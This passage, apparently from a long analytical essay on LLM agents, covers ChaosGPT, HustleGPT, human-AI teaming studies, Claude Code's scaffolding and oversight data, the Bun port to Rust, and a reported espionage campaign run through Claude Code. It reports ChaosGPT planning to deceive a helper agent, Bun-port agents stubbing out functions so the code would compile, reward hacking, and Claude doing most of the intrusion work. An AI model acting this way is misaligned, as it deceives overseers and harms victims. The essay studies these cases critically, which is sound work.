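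Two research papers help to separate the causes. *AutoGen* (2023), which introduced a rival framework, reports trouble getting AutoGPT to follow the rules of MiniWoB++, a benchmark of small tasks on web pages. But in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023), agents in AutoGPT's style beat programs that researchers had trained for the same tasks by imitation. GPT-4 did best among the models, and it improved further when a smaller expert model suggested actions for it to consider. These agents worked on set tasks, with prompts the researchers had adapted to them. Chen similarly observed that the method worked where there was a fixed menu of actions and broke down on the open internet.

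### Compounding errors

A piece of arithmetic became the standard explanation for such failures. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds with probability 95% whatever happened before, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. With steps that succeed 99% of the time, it is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%. Xiao's small task of 50 steps would succeed only 8% of the time at 95% reliability, and 61% at 99%. On this reckoning, a system that looks dependable at each step is useless for long work, and small gains in reliability make a great difference.

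The calculation assumes that nobody checks anything, so it suits a fixed script better than an agent. A loop receives the result of each step before it takes the next one. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds and *d* the chance that the loop notices a failure and tries the step again, with the same odds. The step then comes out right in the end with probability *q*, where

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*dq*, and so *q* = *p* / (1 − *d*(1 − *p*)).

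With *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.8, *q* is about 0.99, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 81%. On average, this takes less than one extra attempt over the whole task. Noticing errors therefore helps as much here as making four fifths fewer of them.

This works only if something reveals the error and the second attempt differs from the first. A failed test reveals an error plainly. BabyAGI's invented forecast did not, because nothing in the loop could contradict it, and a second call to the same model would probably have approved it too. With the unauthorised tweet, the loop got a clear error message, but *d* was still low because the model failed to use it. AI companies later began training models for agent work, which can raise both *p* and *d*.

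Errors in a loop also depend on each other. An invented file name stays in the history and makes the next step more likely to go wrong. If a task needs a password that the agent lacks, every attempt fails for the same reason. Because failures cluster in this way, the standard figure can be too high or too low. An average reliability of 95% over 20 steps means one failure per run on average. If every run had exactly one failure, no run would succeed, but if one run in twenty failed at every step and the others had no failures, 95% of runs would succeed. The reliability of single steps is therefore a poor guide to the success of whole tasks, unless one also knows how failures cluster and how often the loop repairs them.

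### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023, six days after AutoGPT's release, somebody posted a YouTube video titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". The video, about 25 minutes long, showed a modified AutoGPT at work. It got over 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture.

News reports disagree about the model. In The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it is GPT-3.5, the older and weaker one, while NDTV named GPT-4. AutoGPT could use either. The role was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", and IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying To Destroy Humanity* listed the five goals with the explanations attached to them:

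1. Destroy humanity, because the AI sees humans as a threat to its survival.
2. Establish global dominance, by gathering as much power and as many resources as possible.
3. Cause chaos and destruction, for its own amusement or as an experiment.
4. Control humanity through manipulation, using social media to brainwash followers.
5. Attain immortality, through continued existence, replication and evolution.

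The user chose continuous mode. The software displayed a warning and asked for confirmation. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* reported that the user typed "y". After that, the loop needed no further approval.

Futurism quoted ChaosGPT's first reply. Under "thoughts", ChaosGPT wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. Under "reasoning", it wrote that this would help with chaos, dominance and eventually immortality. The plan had three steps: search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results, and work the weapons into long-term planning. The "criticism" field was meant for faults in the plan, but it contained a remark about getting help from other GPT agents.

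The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the Soviet nuclear bomb of 1961 and the most powerful weapon ever detonated. According to The Decoder, the program then generated a chain of reasoning that getting such a weapon would take power, that power would come from manipulating people, and that this had to be done legally. The legal condition doesn't fit the goal of destroying humanity, and it probably came from AutoGPT's fixed prompt, which favored strategies without legal complications. The program chose Twitter as the place to manipulate people, citing its 300 million active users.

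The program also started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, and asked it to research deadly weapons. The second agent replied that it stood for peace. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT then generated a plan to deceive the agent into ignoring its programming, but the plan failed and the program went back to searching Google.

Two tweets appeared that day. One called the Tsar Bomba the most powerful nuclear device ever and included the question, "what would happen if I got my hands on one?" The other described humans as destructive and selfish and announced a commitment to eliminating them. How the tweets were posted is unclear. Futurism's list of tools from the video included web browsing, files, other GPT agents and running code, but not posting tweets. Some weeks later, Chen still mentioned posting tweets as a feature volunteers might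 add to AutoGPT. The user had modified the program and may have added this feature, or may have posted the tweets by hand. If the user posted them by hand, ChaosGPT was partly a human-AI composite, because its user performed the only action that reached anyone.

The video ended without further progress. The account had 19 followers when Vice first looked, and on 9 April it began trying to recruit internet celebrities. It later passed 7,000 followers, and IFLScience found it offering rewards to people who would accept its superiority.

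### What ChaosGPT is evidence of

Some commentators focused on the person who gave ChaosGPT its goals. *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, used ChaosGPT as an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each do something alone, so the least cautious of them decides for everybody. If one user in 100,000 would give an agent such a goal, the chance that someone does is 1% among 1,000 users and nearly 100% among a million. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* wrote that they had imagined complicated scenarios of AI deception, but now expected that "some idiot will plain code up ChaosGPT-5 in 10 minutes". Futurism also found the experiment worrying mostly because of the human motives behind it.

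One case is enough to support this reading, and it came within a week. The user may well have been joking or looking for viewers, so the video does not prove that anybody sincerely wants an agent to destroy humanity. The user's sincerity would matter less with a capable enough system, since the system would receive the same text either way.

A goal in the prompt does not make a system more competent. ChaosGPT's abilities came from the model and a handful of tools, which could not reliably do even simple tasks such as planning a birthday party. Some people therefore take the episode as proof that typing a goal does very little, but this becomes less reassuring as models improve. AutoGPT's users chose the model in a settings file, so the person behind ChaosGPT could have switched to a stronger one without changing the goals.

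Whether ChaosGPT was committed to its goals is harder to judge. It kept to the law, published its intentions, and gave up on its helper after one failed attempt to trick it. A system committed to destroying humanity would do none of these things if it had any understanding of its situation. The goals also read like a character sketch, including the villain's amusement, and a model trained to continue text will write a villain's lines. That explains the tweets at least as well as any steering toward extinction does. But a committed system with a memory of 4,000 words and poor judgement might have behaved the same way, so we can't tell from the video whether ChaosGPT's commitment or its ability was weak. Testing this would require giving a capable model a goal and seeing whether it keeps to it under pressure.

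The helper's refusal is relevant to both readings. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to turn down requests like this one. If The Decoder was right about the model, the same network refused as a helper and wrote the plans when a prompt cast it as a villain. Training had given the model some resistance to such requests, but in that case a different framing was enough to overcome it.

### The five questions

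The user set ChaosGPT's goals, and the software stored them as a few lines of text that it placed in every prompt. Replacing those lines would have turned the same program into Story-GPT. The argument that language agents lower the risk starts from the fact that anyone can read and edit such goals.

The agent persisted because, in continuous mode, the software called the model again after every reply, regardless of its content, until someone pressed Ctrl+C. This persistence lasted only for that run, because AutoGPT erased most kinds of memory each time it started. A second run would have started over from the typed goals, unlike runs of later scaffolds that keep memory between runs.

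There is little evidence of ChaosGPT planning around obstacles. After the refusal, it attempted one deception and then switched to something easier. None of the reports describes it trying to prevent a shutdown, though its fifth goal called for continued existence and replication, and it could run code on its user's computer. Such an attempt would still have been poor evidence for Carlsmith's argument, which concerns power and survival as instrumental goals. ChaosGPT's user typed those goals in directly, so the experiment could not show whether a system would arrive at them by itself. It was also more a case of misuse than misalignment, because the program pursued what its user had asked for.

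ChaosGPT's goals covered all of humanity and had no end point, but the system only searched Google and posted from a Twitter account. Entrepreneur-GPT's goal, "Increase net worth", had no end point either, and a user who left it running overnight would probably have ended up with only a bill from OpenAI.

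## HustleGPT and other pairings where a person does the acting

Two weeks before AutoGPT appeared, Jackson Greathouse Fall, a designer in Oklahoma City who ran a small branding studio, gave GPT-4 nearly the same goal as Entrepreneur-GPT's and did the scaffold's work himself. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, he and a friend were trying for fun to make the model misbehave. In Mercury's *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023), Fall recalls a first prompt that described a ruthless robot entrepreneur with no moral compass. GPT-4 refused, so he made the character law-abiding and gave it $100 to invest. According to Concha's *HustleGPT* (2023), GPT-4 replied with a plan to buy a used lawnmower for $50, print flyers and mow lawns. Fall wanted to stay at his computer, so he added "No manual labor."

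Mollman (2023) prints the final prompt in *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they're using it*. The prompt named the model HustleGPT and said Fall was its "human counterpart", who could act for it in the physical world. The model had $100, and its only goal was to turn that into as much money as possible in the shortest time without breaking the law. Fall promised to do everything it said and keep it updated on the cash total. He posted the prompt on Twitter and invited people to follow along.

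### What Fall did, and where the money came from

GPT-4's new plan was an affiliate marketing site, which earns a commission when readers buy products through its links. It left the subject to Fall, but he told it to choose, and it picked eco-friendly products. The first web address it suggested cost too much, so they settled on GreenGadgetGuru.com for $8.16. Fall asked for a logo prompt and pasted it word for word into the image generator DALL-E, although as a designer he thought it was a bad idea, then redrew the result by hand. GPT-4 also specified the page layout and wrote an article about kitchen gadgets that named real products. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 allotted $40 of the remaining $62.84 to advertising on Facebook and Instagram.

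Fall's Twitter thread spread much faster than the business grew. More than 20 million people saw his posts within two days, and some of them wanted to invest. The first paid $100 for 4% of the revenue, and Fall (2023) reported $163.84 in cash after one day. Another paid $500 for 2%, which valued the company at $25,000, and Fall announced that valuation. He put offers to GPT-4 and passed on its answers. When a freelance web developer asked for a share of the profits, GPT-4 offered 1.5% of revenue if he stayed a year, and the developer accepted. Greg Isenberg, who hosts The Startup Ideas Podcast, paid $65 for an advertisement in the thread after GPT-4 approved it.

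Accounts of how much Fall raised differ. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* reports about $7,800 in investments after four days, while Mercury says that Fall took no more funding after reaching $1,378.84. Fall claimed $130 in revenue, mostly from promoted tweets, and the site never made a sale, so nearly all the money came from people who had read about the experiment. One critic quoted in Know Your Meme's *HustleGPT* pointed out that the thread was the main source of income and had not been HustleGPT's idea. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether GPT-4 could run a business, because Fall's thread unintentionally brought in more money than the business did.

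Fall had promised daily updates for 30 days, but they soon slowed. In late March he told a reporter that an "AI directed website" was moving at human speed. On 12 April he tweeted that HustleGPT would take second place to his other work, and some followers accused him of swindling them. By then he was spending much of his time on Makeshift, an online community for people experimenting with AI, which he had thought up without ChatGPT. The business's website still had only one article, and the rest was placeholder text. Harrison Dupré, in *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?*, found a few months later that the address returned an error page. She could not establish whether the investors' money had ever gone into the business. Mein-MMO's *User gives ChatGPT 100 dollars to "make as much profit as possible"* reports that in March 2025 Fall described the time of the project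 as a very dark period in his life, so he may have stopped for more serious reasons than boredom.

### Who supplied what

The table divides the functions of an agent between the two.

| Function | Fall | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Wrote it, ruled out manual labour, and on the second day set a target of $100,000 | Nothing |
| Plans | Rejected the lawnmower plan and asked for each next step | The business idea, the page layout, the advertising budget, the terms for investors |
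| Text | Wrote the prompts and the tweets | The article, the logo prompt, answers to offers |
| Memory between sessions | Kept the accounts and reported the cash total and other news | Nothing beyond the text it received |
| Persistence | Came back with another prompt | A further suggestion whenever he asked |
| Actions | Bought the web address, built the site, hired people, took payments | Nothing |
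| Decision to stop | Stopped | Nothing |

GPT-4 could not hold money or log in to anything, so Fall had to carry out every step that reached the outside world. He told the podcast that he most wished it could take those steps itself. It had written working code for one of his other websites in ten minutes, but he still had to log in, paste the code, run it and publish it. Fall could have designed a site about green gadgets without GPT-4, though he was no programmer and the work would have taken longer. But a new shopping blog by a designer working alone would hardly have drawn 20 million views, and neither would a GPT-4 business plan that nobody carried out.

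AutoGPT's continuous mode ran until someone stopped it, whereas HustleGPT advanced only when Fall acted. When he stopped writing, the goal was still in the saved conversation, but the model received no more calls and the project ended without anyone shutting it down. The goal in the original prompt had no end point, though Fall set a target of $100,000 the next day. In principle, a person and a model with an open-ended goal could keep accumulating money for years, but this project lasted weeks.

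Fall thought the experiment was safe because HustleGPT had to act through him. He thought a more powerful system that could act for itself, with no directive except to make money, might be catastrophic. Yet in the same interview he said that he would never make a decision himself and would send every offer to the bot. The two statements are hard to reconcile because, by Carlsmith's reasoning, a person who carries out every instruction may give no more protection than software that does so. Fall did constrain HustleGPT when he refused to mow lawns, but he went ahead with the logo against his own professional judgement.

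Other people who copied the experiment made more of the decisions themselves. AI Co-Founded's *HustleGPT and a 1000 Star Repo* describes how the model first proposed selling basketballs and jerseys to a programmer who kept a public list of such ventures. He didn't want to do that, so he suggested his own existing idea, a set of scripts for learning to program, and the model agreed. He made no sales. By late March, the New Statesman found about 190 ventures on his list, 26 of which claimed to be making money. He counted a venture as making money if it had earned a dollar.

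### How well such pairs perform

Fall was needed because the model could not act. In other work a machine can do the whole job, and the question is whether adding a person improves the result. Chess players have tested this the longest. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, introduced advanced chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team and the person makes the final choice of move. In 2005 Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who promoted computer-assisted play, won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the strongest chess computer. Correspondence players exchange moves by mail or email and may spend days on each.

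The human contribution shrank as the programs improved. In 2006, a program on an ordinary computer beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that comparing the best human with a program was no longer relevant after 2005, though it says people still play a part in researching openings. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* is by a player who won a North American tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses and now describes correspondence chess as a warning to other professions. Winning by that margin requires opponents who make mistakes, and players who consult a strong program make far fewer.

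Simple arithmetic shows why a weaker human partner can hurt. Suppose a program proposes an answer to each case and a person may override it. Let *r* be the share of cases the person overrides. On those cases, let *h* be how often the person is right and *m* how often the program would have been. Then

accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the program alone = *r*(*h* − *m*).

The person improves the result only if they are right more often than the program when the two disagree. Being good on average doesn't guarantee this, and someone who is worse than the program on average can still help if they know when to intervene.

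In practice, people who perform worse than the AI on average usually seem to intervene in the wrong places. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis compared them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, the second result would be a loss of 2.3 points.

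The average combines two opposite effects. When the person alone was better than the AI alone, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding the person made things worse (*g* = −0.54). One experiment found both effects using the same design on two tasks. On telling bird species apart, people got 81% right, the program 73%, and the pair 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55%, the same kind of program 73%, and the pair 69%. If people overrode the program on a fifth of the reviews, the formula implies that their accuracy on those reviews was 20 percentage points lower than the program's would have been. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

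*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn how to work with the AI. That is plausible for a volunteer who uses a new program for an hour, but it explains chess less well, because correspondence players had years of practice with their programs.

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was older than today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the work for generative AI, using a pipeline of AI agents to search for papers and extract the numbers. It found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 420 papers, pairs beat people alone by *g* = 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, pairs did worse than the better partner, with *g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers. This loss is larger than in the 2024 analysis,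 but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real. The pipeline can misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage themselves.

The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation and other features of those experiments may explain it. Fall and GPT-4 divided their work this way, but the 2024 analysis would have excluded their case because it left out tasks that one partner cannot do alone. If the person mainly contributes the ability to act, that contribution disappears once the model has tools, as it did for most of the work in the later espionage campaign run through Claude Code. A firm looking only at average performance would then often have reason to drop the person, though Vaccaro and colleagues make an exception for people who prevent rare, very damaging errors.

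### Drivers and navigation software

Fall could end HustleGPT because the whole arrangement depended on him. But in Gwern's example of drivers who follow Google Maps, millions of people each contribute one trip, so it makes no difference if one driver quits.

Suppose 1,000 drivers go to the same town every morning. The motorway always takes 30 minutes. The road through a village takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. The software shows each driver the faster road. Drivers keep switching to the village road until it also takes 30 minutes, which happens only when all 1,000 are on it. Everyone then spends 30 minutes on the trip, the same as if the village road did not exist, and 1,000 cars pass through the village. If only 500 took the village road, they would need 20 minutes and the others 30, for an average of 25.

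The combined system steers cars into the village every morning and adjusts when something gets in the way, though no driver set out to fill the village with traffic. Each driver wanted to get to work, and the programmers wrote a rule that compares travel times. If residents put in speed bumps, the software detects slower traffic and may send drivers down a side street instead. A later section covers whether a crowd like this, or even a pair like Fall and GPT-4, should count as one agent, but it is easier to identify what controls the system than what its goal is. If the company changed its rule to spread cars across both roads, most drivers would follow the new directions without wanting anything different. The village can also close its road, in which case the software would stop recommending it and the drivers would go back to the motorway.

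## Commercial coding agents

Coding agents take over the steps that Fall had to carry out for GPT-4, such as pasting in its code and running it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can read and edit files on a programmer's computer, run programs there and continue from the results. According to an Anthropic announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Claude Code's revenue was running at $1 billion a year six months after its public release.

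### Inside the scaffold

Codex begins each turn by assembling a prompt from three parts: general rules for the agent, such as coding standards; the tools it can use; and the input (InfoQ, 2026). The input contains the user's request, details of the local computer, and files such as AGENTS.md, in which a project's programmers write instructions. The general rules are the system prompt, which serves the same purpose as the fixed text that AutoGPT put around its users' goals.

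AutoGPT gave the model a short list of commands, and Xiao blamed many of its failures on that. Claude Code gives the model the shell, a command line that can run almost any program on the machine. The output of these programs leaves the model little room to make up results. A compiler, which turns source code into something the computer can run, lists the errors it finds, and a test either passes or fails.

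By default, Claude Code asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, repeated approvals lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A sandbox can avoid this by isolating the tools so that they can do little damage, but each new capability needs configuring. Users can also skip the prompts with the option "--dangerously-skip-permissions", the counterpart of AutoGPT's "--continuous", but Anthropic considers this unsafe in most situations. Anthropic has since added auto mode, which it describes as a safer way to skip the prompts.

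A sub-agent is a second agent loop that the first one starts, with its own context window and task. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, Claude Code has the most sophisticated sub-agent system. It comes with sub-agents for searching a project, planning a design and running tests, and users can define others by writing a prompt and choosing the tools, the maximum number of turns and the permission mode. Stopping the main agent also stops its sub-agents. Claude Code shows no permission prompts for sub-agents that run in the background, so any limits on them have to come from settings chosen beforehand.

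Claude Code also has a feature called dynamic workflows. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the model writes a script that starts sub-agents, up to 16 at a time and 1,000 in all, and holds their intermediate results. So the model writes the part of the scaffold that determines what runs next, whereas BabyAGI's programmer fixed the order of its five steps in advance.

Long runs still fill the context window. In tests for *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, Claude Code compacted the history at about 160,000 tokens, or 80% of its window, and Codex at about 245,000, or 90%. Claude Code also keeps notes in files that outlast a session. Programmers write one, CLAUDE.md, and the model writes another, MEMORY.md, which the software adds to the prompt in each session. Unlike in AutoGPT, text the model wrote last week can affect what it does today, even if the user has never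 read it.

### What training adds

AutoGPT's developers could not influence how OpenAI trained GPT-4, but Anthropic and OpenAI control both the model and the scaffold in their products, and they train the model for the work it will do in that scaffold. The first Codex model, codex-1, was a version of OpenAI's o3 further trained for software engineering, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. OpenAI also trained later Codex models to carry a task across several context windows, as *SWE-Milestone* notes.

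Much of this is reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. For example, the training software might give the model a project with a bug in it and a test that fails because of the bug. The model works on the project in an agent loop for perhaps fifty rounds, reading files, changing code and running the program. At the end, the software runs the test. The reward *R* is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. In the simplest textbook version, the software then moves the weights a small distance in the direction

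(*R* − *b*) Σₜ ∇ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

where *b* is the average reward on such tasks, and ∇ gives the change in the weights that most increases the probability of action *a*ₜ in context *c*ₜ. If three attempts in ten succeed, *b* is 0.3. The update then makes the actions in a successful run more likely, with a factor of 0.7, and those in a failed run less likely, with a factor of −0.3. Companies use more elaborate methods and publish few details of them.

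Because the reward applies to the whole run, an early step such as reading an error message gets credit for a test that passes forty rounds later. After training on enough tasks, the model tends to respond to an error with a sensible second attempt, which AutoGPT failed to do when Twitter refused it access. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train the model itself to plan, use tools, check its work and recover from errors.

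This weakens the view that a tool-like model becomes agentic only through what surrounds it. Removing the scaffold still stops the model from acting, but much of the skill stays in the weights, and a loop as simple as BabyAGI's is easy to write again. Leaving out Karnofsky's "execute" step therefore protects less than it did with GPT-4, because anyone who restores the step now gets a competent agent instead of one that keeps repeating itself.

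The goal still comes from the prompt, and this kind of training mostly makes the model better at reaching whatever result the prompt describes. But training could also give the model a general tendency to satisfy checks by any available route, because the reward depends on the check and not on what the programmer meant. If a run passes the check through an improper shortcut, training reinforces the shortcut. This tendency would be in the weights, where it would be harder to delete than a line of AutoGPT's prompt.

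Software suits this training unusually well because a program can check the result quickly. Reid and colleagues contrast software with law, where checking takes a qualified practitioner, and with long-range planning, where nobody can say what the best plan would have been. Agents in those fields may depend more on their scaffolds and less on training. Researchers have separately measured how much a better scaffold adds to the same model.

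### How closely people supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on how people use such an agent. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. It also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public interface, through which other companies' software uses its models, but it could not link those calls into sessions. To protect privacy, Claude classified the conversations and no researcher read them.

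Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. At around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a steady growth of trust, but notes that some people may just be changing a default they dislike. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start, so the figures do not prove that experience changed them.

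Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval of each step with active monitoring. This is plausible, since users who approve every step can object at the prompt and have less need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The figures don't show whether monitoring catches the important problems, because they don't count harmful steps that users overlook.

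Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. Users may have tried harder tasks or trusted the product more, and the product itself was improving.

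The agent also paused on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), while 11% of pauses were to get approval. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so training can limit persistence as well as strengthen it. It is unknown whether the agent stops at the right moments. Some of the pauses may also come from product features, such as a mode in which the agent plans before it acts.

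In the sample from the public interface, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 of the calls, or 0.8%, looked irreversible, but Anthropic could not tell real actions from tests or see whether a person reviewed the results later. In another analysis, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the program.

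### What the companies disclose

Other researchers cannot check these figures, because only Anthropic has the records. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected what developers disclose publicly about 30 agent products, and asked the developers for corrections. They looked for 45 pieces of information on each product, eight of them about safety. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 (56%) were empty. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the products, and found testing by outsiders for only three.

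Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Claude Code and Codex were two of the four products with a system card, a developer's report on safety tests, for the agent itself. Judging the industry by these two products would overstate how much developers disclose about safety. Staufer and colleagues argue that dangerous behaviour can come from an agent's planning, tools and memory as well as its model's abilities, so a card for the model alone can miss many risks. The index's compilers did not test the products. The index can show that command-line agents ask before they edit files, but not how often people turn these requests off.

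### The Bun port

The usage figures cover interactive sessions, in which a person is at the keyboard. A single large project gives a better view of work that continues for days. In December 2025, Anthropic acquired Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and that Claude Code runs on. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of its crashes and memory leaks, so he tried translating it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. The work took 11 days in May, and Sumner published his account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), in July.

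Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 dynamic workflows on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. At the peak, 64 instances of Claude ran at once, 16 in each of four workflows. Typically, one instance made a change, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers received only the change and a prompt to assume it was wrong, not the first instance's reasoning.

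| Stage | What the instances did | What exposed mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Wrote a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory | Reviewing instances, then Sumner's own reading |
| Translation | Converted 1,448 files | Reviewing instances only, as nothing ran yet |
| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 errors | The Rust compiler |
| Starting up | Got Bun's commands to run | Crashes |
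| Testing | Fixed failures on six platforms | Bun's existing tests, with over a million checks |

A compiler and a test suite from before the port revealed thousands of mistakes, which kept this loop from collapsing as AutoGPT's did. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full test run.

Sumner also had to correct the process several times. Two minutes into the translation, several instances ran commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes, which interfered with one another's work. He had the workflow rewritten to forbid those commands. Later, when told to get all the parts to compile, instances replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which met the wording of the goal but defeated its purpose. Some also added long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph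 of justification. The behaviour stopped within hours. The mistake was easy to correct because it was clearly visible, and nothing in the account suggests that the agents resisted the new rule.

Sumner chose the goal and the language. He decided to translate everything at once and to keep the old design so that his team would still understand the code. He spent about three hours working out the translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then read outputs for most of the 11 days. Before merging the new code into the main version, he checked that the tests were really running and ran commands of his own. He also decided that merging the code would not mean releasing it yet.

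Sumner could not have approved the work step by step. The instances made 6,502 commits, or saved sets of changes, including 695 in the busiest hour, about one every five seconds. Checking each one for a minute would have taken him 108 hours, almost ten hours a day. He mostly checked the reviewers' work, and when he found a fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of the code.

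At Anthropic's public prices, the port would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig. The model produced 690 million tokens, nearly 700 for each of the million lines that ended up in Bun. A line of code takes perhaps a dozen tokens, so most of the output went into reasoning, reviews and discarded versions. The model is stateless, so the software had to resend the context with each call. It sent 78 billion tokens in all, 72 billion of which the servers had stored from earlier calls.

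The port passed every test but still had errors. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before and then broke. In one, a line that looked almost the same in both languages updated a record while checking a condition. Rust removes such checks from the finished product, so the update ran only in the version programmers use for debugging.

Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, and a stable release of Bun followed by late August. The company Prisma tried the port on its own servers and found that it behaved better than the old release, but added that people still needed to review the translated code and audit the parts that Rust's memory checks do not cover.

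The claim about saved labour is weaker. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a year, but nobody tested this, and he works for the company that sells the agent. One success also doesn't show how often such ports succeed, since failed ones are seldom written up. The agent could also check its work against the old program, and most projects have no such reference. Paul Dix, quoted by Willison, thinks this objection undersells the result, because anyone who can build a way to check the work could get the same benefit. That may be right for software, but in other fields building such a check is often the hard part.

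### Who does the wrapping

Anthropic and OpenAI now build the agent loop themselves, sell it and train their models to work in it. People who predicted that others would turn tools into agents were right, but they often pictured an outsider adding a loop to a finished model, as Richards did with AutoGPT, and understated how much would change. Gwern's economic argument also fits the evidence fairly well, because oversight has become less frequent without disappearing. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps, and Sumner supervised 64 instances at once.

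None of this shows an agent with the motives that Carlsmith's argument requires. Sumner's goal had an end point, and once the tests passed, the agents had no use for more time or computing power. But his account and Anthropic's figures would be unlikely to reveal such motives. Anthropic counted approvals, interruptions and minutes, so a turn in which an agent misled its user about what it had done would be counted as an ordinary, uninterrupted turn.

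## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Eight months before the Bun port, a group of spies organised work in Claude Code in much the same way as Sumner later did. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts involved and notified organisations that the group had attacked. It published its findings on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

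Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the steps of the attacks themselves. In a blog post accompanying the report, Anthropic put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". An operator began a campaign by entering a target, so the figure seems to apply to each target. For thirty targets, operators would have made at most 180 decisions, and probably far fewer because most of the attacks failed.

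### Who decided what

People chose the targets and built the scaffold, which Anthropic calls a framework, from Claude Code and existing security-testing tools. Nobody could have kept up with Claude Code's usual requests for approval during the campaign, so people made a few larger decisions instead.

Once an operator had entered a target, instances of Claude surveyed its systems without further guidance, often for several targets at once. Claude then looked for weaknesses, tested them and wrote up what it found. A person read the findings and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Later, people also decided whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and which data to take and keep. Between these decisions, Claude worked out which systems the passwords opened and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Afterwards, the group apparently handed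 its access to other teams.

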